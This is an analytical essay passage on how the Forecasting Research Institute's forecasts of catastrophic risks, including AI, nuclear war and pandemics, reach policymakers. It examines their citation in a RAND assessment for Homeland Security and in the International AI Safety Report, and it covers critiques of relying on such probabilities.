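None of this contradicts Rosenberg. Agencies hold many meetings they never announce, and a talk to CBO's staff would not appear on the agenda of its outside advisers. National security officials would have even less reason to publish a briefing. Freedom of information requests to CAISI or the British department might turn up meeting records that a web search doesn't. For now, the only public evidence for these contacts is FRI's own account.

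### What each format lets an official do

FRI's published work is easier to examine. An official can use its monthly posts on LEAP to check whether a planning assumption is far from what specialists expect, and can compare answers to repeated questions to see whether expectations have changed. A regulator could use the answers to FRI's question about when a major government would restrict a model's release to see how soon others expect action, but not to judge whether acting would be wise.

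The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has condensed its biosecurity study into a short memo. The size of the panel and the key findings are at the top, so an official can take in the result in a few minutes. A short version can leave out an important condition, as FRI's online key findings did with the requirement for closed weights.

Officials can use the AIRO dashboard to look up the language models' current estimate of the risk of a catastrophe and see whether it has changed since some event, without waiting months for the next panel survey. But they can't tell from a change in the estimate how to respond, and the estimate could also change because FRI changed which models it uses.

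Conditional policy forecasts come closest to the choices officials face. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists them among its main kinds of work, such as forecasts about policies for reducing nuclear risk. An official could compare the cost of the institute's two biosecurity safeguards with the reduction in risk it reported for them. Rosenberg says that decision-makers often find these forecasts the most helpful, and that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, cannot easily supply them. Markets have no good way to measure what a policy would cause. They also reward people poorly for forecasting distant or unlikely events, and give traders a reason to keep their arguments to themselves.

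With all of these formats, officials usually have to take the question as FRI wrote it. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the incoming US administration, Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024) argue that officials should help write the questions. Their proposal is about crowd forecasting for the intelligence agencies, not FRI. They think IARPA's tournaments favored questions that were easy to write and score over questions that were relevant to policy. In the version published by the Federation of American Scientists, they also recommend giving policymakers a simple way to request forecasts, including the results in regular briefings, and training senior leaders to read probabilities.

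Better questions might not be enough. Turan and colleagues write that earlier attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis failed largely because of internal politics, and that it was hard to get leaders to give busy analysts a reason to take part. They therefore want agencies to present forecasts as an addition to traditional analysis, not a replacement. They also propose reviewing how forecasts influenced decisions and what happened afterwards. If an agency published such reviews, outsiders could check some of the claims they now have to take on trust.

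### What officials need from forecasts

Tetlock and Karger discussed the same problem at a conference in June 2026 with Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Karger said that researchers often begin with the academic literature when they should begin with the questions policymakers care about. Tetlock complained that the experts who advise policymakers use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. This vagueness protects the adviser but gives an official little to plan with. He added that prominent experts have little reason to be more precise, because the best they can do in a contest of numerical forecasts is tie, and they lose status if they are wrong.

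Kayyem wanted to know which preparations would save the most lives, which most of FRI's headline forecasts don't show. She assumes that disasters will happen and judges officials by how much harm they prevent. If an event that could have killed 100,000 people kills 4,000, she counts the 96,000 lives saved as the success. A forecast of whether a disaster will happen is therefore of limited use to her.

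FRI's biosecurity study comes closer because it estimates the effect of safeguards, but its question has a threshold of 100,000 deaths. If better hospital planning cut an epidemic's death toll from 900,000 to 150,000, that would be an enormous success by Kayyem's standard, yet the answer to FRI's question would be "yes" either way. A forecast of the number of deaths under each policy would capture the difference, though it would be harder to make.

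She also said that predictions should inform officials' decisions up to the point of action, but that a person must then exercise judgement and take responsibility. This limit matters more as FRI turns to forecasts by language models. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, and to let researchers ask their exact question and supply confidential documents. That would make it much easier to fit FRI's questions to an official's problem, but would also make the reasoning behind a forecast harder for the public to inspect.

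### Abramovitch's case against funding forecasting

Rosenberg wrote his account because Marcus Abramovitch had argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. Abramovitch ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, and has made tens of thousands of dollars on a real-money market. He said he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, but that he had come to believe it wasn't.

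He compared forecasting to blockchain, another tool whose enthusiasts look for problems to solve with it. He estimated that effective altruist funders had spent close to $100 million on the field and that people had put thousands of person-years into it. After that much money and work, he thought, supporters should be able to point to better decisions, as animal welfare campaigners can point to hens out of cages and malaria charities to lives saved. He suspected that forecasting survived because its supporters enjoy feeling productive and being right when others are wrong.

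Others disputed Abramovitch's figures. One defender of forecasting put Coefficient Giving's spending at about $50 million over nearly a decade, while another commenter gave $15.9 million for 2025 alone. Abramovitch's total covers more funders, so the numbers need not conflict. The same defender thought the public forecasting platforms had been excellent value because tens of thousands of people use them for free. But he added that FRI, like any applicant, should find a specific way to justify millions of dollars a year if it wanted that much.

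### Rosenberg's reply and the objections to it

Rosenberg said the right comparison was with think tanks and with organisations that publish data for general use, such as Our World in Data. Their benefits are spread widely and hard to trace to particular decisions. He pointed to citations in official reports and the press, and to the billions of dollars that governments will probably spend on AI's economic effects. He argued that economists will greatly influence that spending, so it is worth recording their predictions now to learn whether to trust them.

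He also conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it, and that he was underwhelmed by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI's capabilities. He thought it would be much more useful if FRI could identify which experts to trust, and said the institute was trying to do so through LEAP. He remained uncertain whether the work would have enough impact in future.

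Abramovitch was not persuaded, and warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it. He offered to sign a confidentiality agreement so that he could see the private evidence. He also proposed that FRI measure its impact by multiplying the estimated value of a better decision by how much FRI had raised the chance of it. He said that wide and diffuse benefits were no reason to fund FRI ahead of anything else with similar benefits.

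Another commenter objected that showing that forecasts informed a policy isn't enough, because the influence could have been harmful. Rosenberg agreed, and explained that FRI had shown its confidential case studies mainly to its funders and let them assess their value. The funders have reason to find out whether their money was well spent, but they also chose to fund FRI, and outsiders cannot see what they concluded. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, but that doesn't establish what it concluded, since it still makes forecasting grants. Its *Request for Proposals* does say that it expected to support fewer projects than planned in a call for AI forecasting tools.

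Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation for the lack of public evidence, but it gives a sceptic no reason to change their mind, because outsiders would see very little whether FRI had great influence over secret decisions or none. A researcher with a forecasting project of her own suggested describing confidential cases privately to an independent observer, who could judge them together. She was confident that organisations spending more than $100 billion a year are interested in forecasts, but expected the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantive with them. That is a good reason not to treat a presentation at an agency as a sign of influence.

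### Could low estimates have weakened safety policy?

One critic thought that FRI's influence on AI companies might have made matters worse. He considered the XPT superforecasters' 1% chance of human extinction absurdly low. If companies had relied on such views, they might have adopted weaker safeguards. He also doubted that FRI had improved the companies' behaviour, because he thought that their scaling policies were poor or that the companies ignored them for profit.

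Rosenberg answered that FRI's work with companies had mostly been about biological and cybersecurity risks and the safeguards against them. He said superforecasters and experts have largely agreed on these subjects so far. FRI had also finished private research on AI and cybersecurity and planned to publish some of it.

This answers the specific charge fairly well, since a company deciding how to protect a model against misuse in biology has little need for a forecast about extinction, but it does not show that the advice was sound. FRI's biosecurity forecasts have erred in both directions, so a company that relied on them could have prepared too late for some dangers and done more than necessary about others. Outsiders cannot tell whether FRI made the companies' policies safer without knowing which forecasts the companies saw and what they changed.

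### The call for better AI benchmarks

Rosenberg gave one example that outsiders can partly check, though it involves a philanthropic funder rather than a government. In November 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. It had spent $25 million on grants by the time it closed the call in July 2024. Rosenberg wrote that the XPT partly inspired the call, and that FRI had been told so.

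The text of the call supports him. In it, Open Philanthropy argued that existing tests could not settle the debate over how soon AI would transform the economy or become dangerous, and cited the XPT as evidence. Participants had broadly agreed on how fast benchmark scores would rise but still disagreed about the risk, so high scores on those tests would not show who was right. Open Philanthropy also cited early results from FRI's debate between sceptics and people worried about AI as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests could change minds.

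Open Philanthropy therefore wanted to fund tests with tasks that resembled real work. The hardest tasks had to matter enough that an AI able to do them would clearly have large effects, and scores had to rise gradually as AI improved, to give some warning. Open Philanthropy was willing to accept tests that met these conditions even if they cost thousands of dollars to run or needed people to grade them. It hoped the results would help researchers agree and give policymakers a firmer basis for safety rules.

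The evidence that such tests would reduce disagreement is modest, since even the best question in FRI's debate would have removed only about 5% of it. Later results gave stronger support for replacing the old benchmarks, because AI systems reached high scores on them even sooner than the XPT's participants expected.

FRI's tournament, the XPT, served as an argument for the programme, but the call excluded forecasting projects. A companion call covered them. In it, Coefficient Giving named the XPT as an example of the work it wanted to support and expressed particular interest in conditional forecasts.

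The XPT's effect on the call is less clear. Karger was one of 13 outside people Open Philanthropy thanked for comments on a draft, and the call also drew on many criticisms of benchmarks that had nothing to do with FRI. Open Philanthropy might well have launched the call without the tournament. If the tournament raised the chance of the call by 10 percentage points, then by Abramovitch's measure, FRI could take credit for a tenth of whatever the call achieved beyond the next best use of the $25 million. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the tournament raised that chance or how much more the call achieved than the next best use of the money.

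## Where official reports cited the forecasts

FRI's briefings are mostly confidential, but citations of its work in official reports are public. Two documents written for governments draw on its forecasts: a 2024 assessment of catastrophic risks for the US Department of Homeland Security, and the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The US assessment gives both experts' and superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war, but for AI, where the two groups disagreed most, it gives only what appear to be the experts' estimates.

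### An assessment that Congress ordered

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The Act (govinfo, *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*) requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of such risks. The department's science directorate and FEMA asked for help from a research centre that RAND runs for the department.

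The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates its publication to about the end of October 2024 and describes it as the department's own. But RAND's researchers wrote it, and they state that it does not necessarily reflect official opinion or policy. It still has more official standing than an ordinary think-tank report, because a law required the assessment.

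The chapter on definitions uses the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors as an example of how researchers define extinction. The nuclear chapter has a table of FRI's forecasts, the AI chapter has one figure that almost certainly comes from the tournament, and the glossary quotes FRI's descriptions of experts and superforecasters. The source is FRI's August 2023 working paper, which came out before The Unjournal's reviews and the 2025 journal article by Karger and colleagues. The pandemic chapter lists Ord's book and a Metaculus question among its sources, but not the XPT.

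### The nuclear forecasts

The nuclear chapter reports both groups' medians and cites FRI's paper in a footnote. The ratios in the last column below are calculated from RAND's figures.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.83% | 4.1 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% | 2 |
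| Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

This is the fullest use of FRI's numbers in either document. Readers can see how much the groups disagreed and compare their forecasts with other estimates in the same table. For example, the mathematician Martin Hellman put the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, which compounds to about 54% by 2100.

Neither the table nor its notes give FRI's threshold for a catastrophe, which is about 800 million deaths. Elsewhere in the report, Willis and colleagues use a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage as one of their own measures. A reader who applied that threshold to the table would underestimate FRI's death threshold by a factor of 80. The same column also includes Hellman's forecast, which covers any large nuclear war, regardless of how many people it kills.

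The table also omits the number of forecasters. Only about a dozen nuclear specialists took part in the XPT, so their median could have moved noticeably if a few of them had answered differently. The glossary describes experts as specialists in long-run existential risks, which is how FRI described its experts in general, but the experts in this table were chosen for their knowledge of nuclear risk.

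At least one number in the table is wrong. RAND gives Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war as 0.01%, but his figure was about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

The superforecasters' 0.83% for 2050 also looks odd. The forecasts imply an average nuclear war risk of about 0.06% a year until 2030, less than 0.02% a year from 2030 to 2050, and about 0.06% a year after that. It is hard to see why the risk would fall by almost three quarters for 20 years and then return to its old level. Medians can produce such patterns, but 1.83% would give a much steadier risk, so RAND may have miscopied a digit.

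These problems do little to weaken the one conclusion RAND draws from the table, that experts generally think nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction. Both of FRI's groups put the chance well below 1%.

Physics also supports it. Willis and colleagues cite a 1976 estimate that a weapon with a megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so covering all of it would take about 60,000 such weapons, and even then some people in good shelters might survive. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s, but most had yields far below a megaton.

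### The missing superforecasters in the AI chapter

In the AI chapter, Willis and colleagues write that 80 participants in "another study", 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. They don't name or footnote the study, and FRI's paper is not in the chapter's list of sources. But the study is very likely the XPT, which had exactly 80 experts. As in RAND's description, 32 of them specialised in AI and many of the others studied existential risk.

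If RAND is citing the XPT, its sentence omits the 89 superforecasters, who made up more than half of the participants and answered the same question. Their median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, compared with 12% for the AI specialists. RAND also attributes the 5% to all 80 experts, although FRI's headline forecasts for AI come from the AI specialists alone. This sentence, too, omits FRI's threshold for a catastrophe.

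Leaving out the superforecasters' figure, which did not match the experts' 5%, makes expert opinion look more settled than it was. Just before the XPT figure, the chapter lists three surveys of AI researchers, in which the median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. The XPT was a different kind of study, and its agreement with two of these surveys is partly an accident of the questions. The surveys had no deadline and gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, while XPT participants forecast the chance of a smaller disaster by a set date.

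The two chapters may treat the tournament so differently because different people wrote them. RAND credits the nuclear war chapter to Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, and the AI chapter to Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop. An official who read only the AI chapter would learn less about the XPT than one who read only the nuclear chapter, even though the tournament had the most to add on AI.

The AI figure seems to have had little effect on the report's findings. Willis and colleagues treat such surveys as evidence of what AI researchers think, and describe the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as deeply uncertain. The summary's table of the likelihood of each risk includes none of FRI's numbers. The recommendations, such as more federal research and more international dialogue, would make equal sense with the experts' estimates or the superforecasters'. The report is good evidence that FRI's work reached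 researchers whom the government had asked for advice, but not that it changed the advice.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The second edition of that assessment (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to run its secretariat, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The writers had full discretion over the content, made no policy recommendations and did not speak for the governments.

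FRI says that the *International AI Safety Report* cites its work, and the foreword to this edition independently supports that claim. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, writes there that the team used new research by the OECD and FRI to present "more specific scenarios and forecasts" and help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes despite the uncertainty. This is stronger evidence of use than a footnote, because Bengio presents the forecasts as one of the edition's main improvements.

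Bengio does not name the FRI study. It is most likely LEAP, because FRI had published LEAP's first results three months earlier, and they included scenarios for AI in 2030. He also describes the forecasts as a change from the previous edition, from January 2025, which suggests that the team behind that edition relied less on such work, if at all. FRI's statement about that edition remains uncorroborated.

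The executive summary is more cautious than the foreword. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, and they attach no probabilities to these possibilities. Their summary of the next few years also leaves out the views of FRI's panel. Ministers from Britain and India wrote the other two forewords, and neither foreword mentions forecasts.

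Personal links between the two projects may help explain the citation. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the XPT report, belonged to the writing group, and Luca Righetti, a co-author of FRI's biosecurity study, was an informal reviewer. These links make the citation weaker evidence of FRI's reach than one by officials with no connection to the institute. They are not improper, since a report of this kind should recruit people who know the evidence.

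### Documents that look like official citations

There is much less evidence that parliaments, the EU or the OECD cited the forecasts, and some apparent examples do not show that they were used. Bengio names the OECD alongside FRI because both supplied research, which does not mean that the OECD used FRI's forecasts. The Chicago Fed issued a working paper on FRI's survey of economists, but publishing an employee's research does not mean that the bank relied on it. The nearest thing to a Congressional document containing FRI's numbers is RAND's assessment, which Congress ordered but did not write.

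Citations in think-tank reports or in Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI, are a separate category. Officials read these publications, so FRI's forecasts may well reach government through them. But no ministry oversees them or chooses their sources, so a citation there is evidence of interest among researchers.

### What the choice of group does to a decision

RAND printed both groups' nuclear forecasts, so an official can test whether the disagreement would change a decision. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a tenth, and the government will pay for it if it saves at least a million lives on average. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people. Using the experts' forecast of 3.4% for 2050, the programme would save about 2.7 million lives (0.1 × 3.4% × 800 million). Using the superforecasters' 0.83%, it would save about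 660,000, which is below the government's threshold.

If the superforecasters' true median was 1.83%, however, the programme would save about 1.5 million lives and pass the test with either group's forecast, so a single wrong digit could reverse the decision. The number of deaths that counts as a "catastrophe" matters even more. An official who took the word to mean 10 million deaths would calculate, using the experts' forecast, that the programme saves only 34,000 lives, and would reject it whichever group was right.

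In this example, the same programme would save 6.4 million lives by 2100 according to the experts and 3.2 million according to the superforecasters. Both figures are far above the government's threshold, so the groups' disagreement no longer affects whether the programme meets it.

Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, did a much more careful calculation of this kind in his 2023 study of the returns to science. He asked whether funding science is still worthwhile if new discoveries also make it easier to create deadly pathogens. His model compares the world as it is with one in which science pauses for a year. The pause delays improvements in health and income but also delays the arrival of dangerous biotechnology, so people spend a year less exposed to it.

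The value of faster science depends on how dangerous that extra year would be, and Clancy took estimates of this from both of the XPT's groups. The benefits of science comfortably exceed the added danger under the superforecasters' low probabilities, but the danger can outweigh the benefits under the experts' higher ones, especially for someone who also counts the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

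An invented example shows how different forecasts can reverse the result. Suppose a year of faster science is worth as much as saving 2 million lives, but adds one year of exposure to a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. One forecaster puts the yearly chance of that catastrophe at 0.05%, for an expected loss of 400,000 lives, and another puts it at 0.4%, for an expected loss of 3.2 million. The research is worth funding under the first forecast but not the second.

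The break-even probability is 0.25%, because 0.25% of 800 million is 2 million. An official who cannot decide between the forecasters can ask how much weight the more worried one deserves. If that weight is *w*, the combined probability is 0.05% + *w* × 0.35%, which reaches 0.25% when *w* is about 57%. The official then only needs to judge whether the more worried forecaster deserves more weight than that, although this may be as hard as determining the true risk.

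When a report gives only one group's estimate, readers can't see that they have a choice of whose estimate to use. If an official had only the 5% in RAND's AI chapter, any calculation based on it would use the experts' estimate by default.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Some critics think governments should not use such probabilities at all, even when a report gives both groups' estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. (The Narayanan of the RAND report is a different person, Anu Narayanan.) They argue that a government needs a good reason to trust a probability before acting on it, and consider where such a reason might come from.

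RAND's chapter on supervolcanoes relies on a record of similar events, known as a reference class. Geologists have found traces of enough past supereruptions to put the chance of another at about 0.0067% a year, or roughly 0.5% over 75 years. There is no such record for human extinction caused by AI.

A well-tested model can take the place of a long record. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion even if it has never come near the Earth, but AI has no equivalent theory. Willis and colleagues likewise describe both the empirical evidence on AI risk and the rigorous modelling of it as scant.

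That leaves personal judgement, which can still deserve trust if the forecasters have a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can build such a record for very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. It would take about 250 such questions for the evidence to favour the second forecaster by ten to one. Researchers could perhaps find 250 questions about unlikely events such as floods and bank failures, but skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI.

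Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government should be able to justify restrictions on people with reasons those people could accept, and that an estimate based on a few people's intuitions is a poor reason. They still want governments to address AI risk, but through policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They oppose costly restrictions on AI development that make sense only if the risk is high.

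FRI's own results give them some support. In the XPT, estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold between groups, and the public gave far lower answers when asked for odds. Both results suggest that the number depends heavily on who is asked and how.

RAND's researchers share much of this scepticism. They say they did not focus on probabilities because the evidence for many of the risks is sparse, and they doubt that careful questioning of experts would help with very new or poorly understood ones. They worry that ranking such different risks by a single number would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they describe step by step how each disaster could unfold and look for points where governments could intervene.

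### Do officials use probabilities anyway?

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments cannot avoid such judgements. A ministry that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger were very unlikely or impossible to reduce, even if nobody has written down a number. An explicit estimate at least lets others see and challenge that assumption.

The RAND report avoids probabilities for AI, but it finds "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years. It also finds too little evidence that AI would turn other dangers into global catastrophes in that time. A budget official would reasonably read both statements to mean that the risk is low. Yet a few paragraphs later, the chapter reports a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which amounts to at least 40 million expected deaths.

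The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, since people can hold an opinion without compelling evidence for it. But they lead an official toward opposite conclusions, and Willis and colleagues don't explain how to reconcile them. If they had given their own probability, even as a wide range, readers could have compared it with the 5% and asked why it differed.

The *International AI Safety Report* also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. An official who decides how long to wait is judging how likely serious harm is in the meantime.

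This reply shows that officials need to judge likelihood, but it doesn't show that FRI's numbers are better than the judgements officials would make without them. A precise figure can also carry more authority than it deserves, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. The unsourced 5% in RAND's AI chapter is a fair example.

The critics' position is harder to defend for the nuclear chapter, because its table of forecasts is useful even to readers who trust none of the individual numbers. The table shows that estimates of a catastrophe vary widely while estimates of extinction are consistently low. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard would probably exclude it, since Willis and colleagues quote a National Academies study that found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and add that the true probability cannot be known.

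Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nuclear policy does not depend on the table, and RAND's list of remedies supports them. Governments can reduce international tensions, build shelters and stockpile food without settling whether the risk is 4% or 8%. Likewise, several of RAND's suggestions for AI, such as keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release and being able to withdraw them, would help prevent ordinary accidents even if the chance of a catastrophe were tiny.

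RAND's list also includes pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. A pause could do enormous harm because it would delay new medicines and other benefits along with the dangers, so it is hard to judge without some view of how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject a pause on the grounds that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. But rejecting it also relies on a judgement about the risk, since doing so would be a terrible mistake if the experts were right that AI has a 12% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% would make the case for a pause much weaker, though that chance is still far from negligible.
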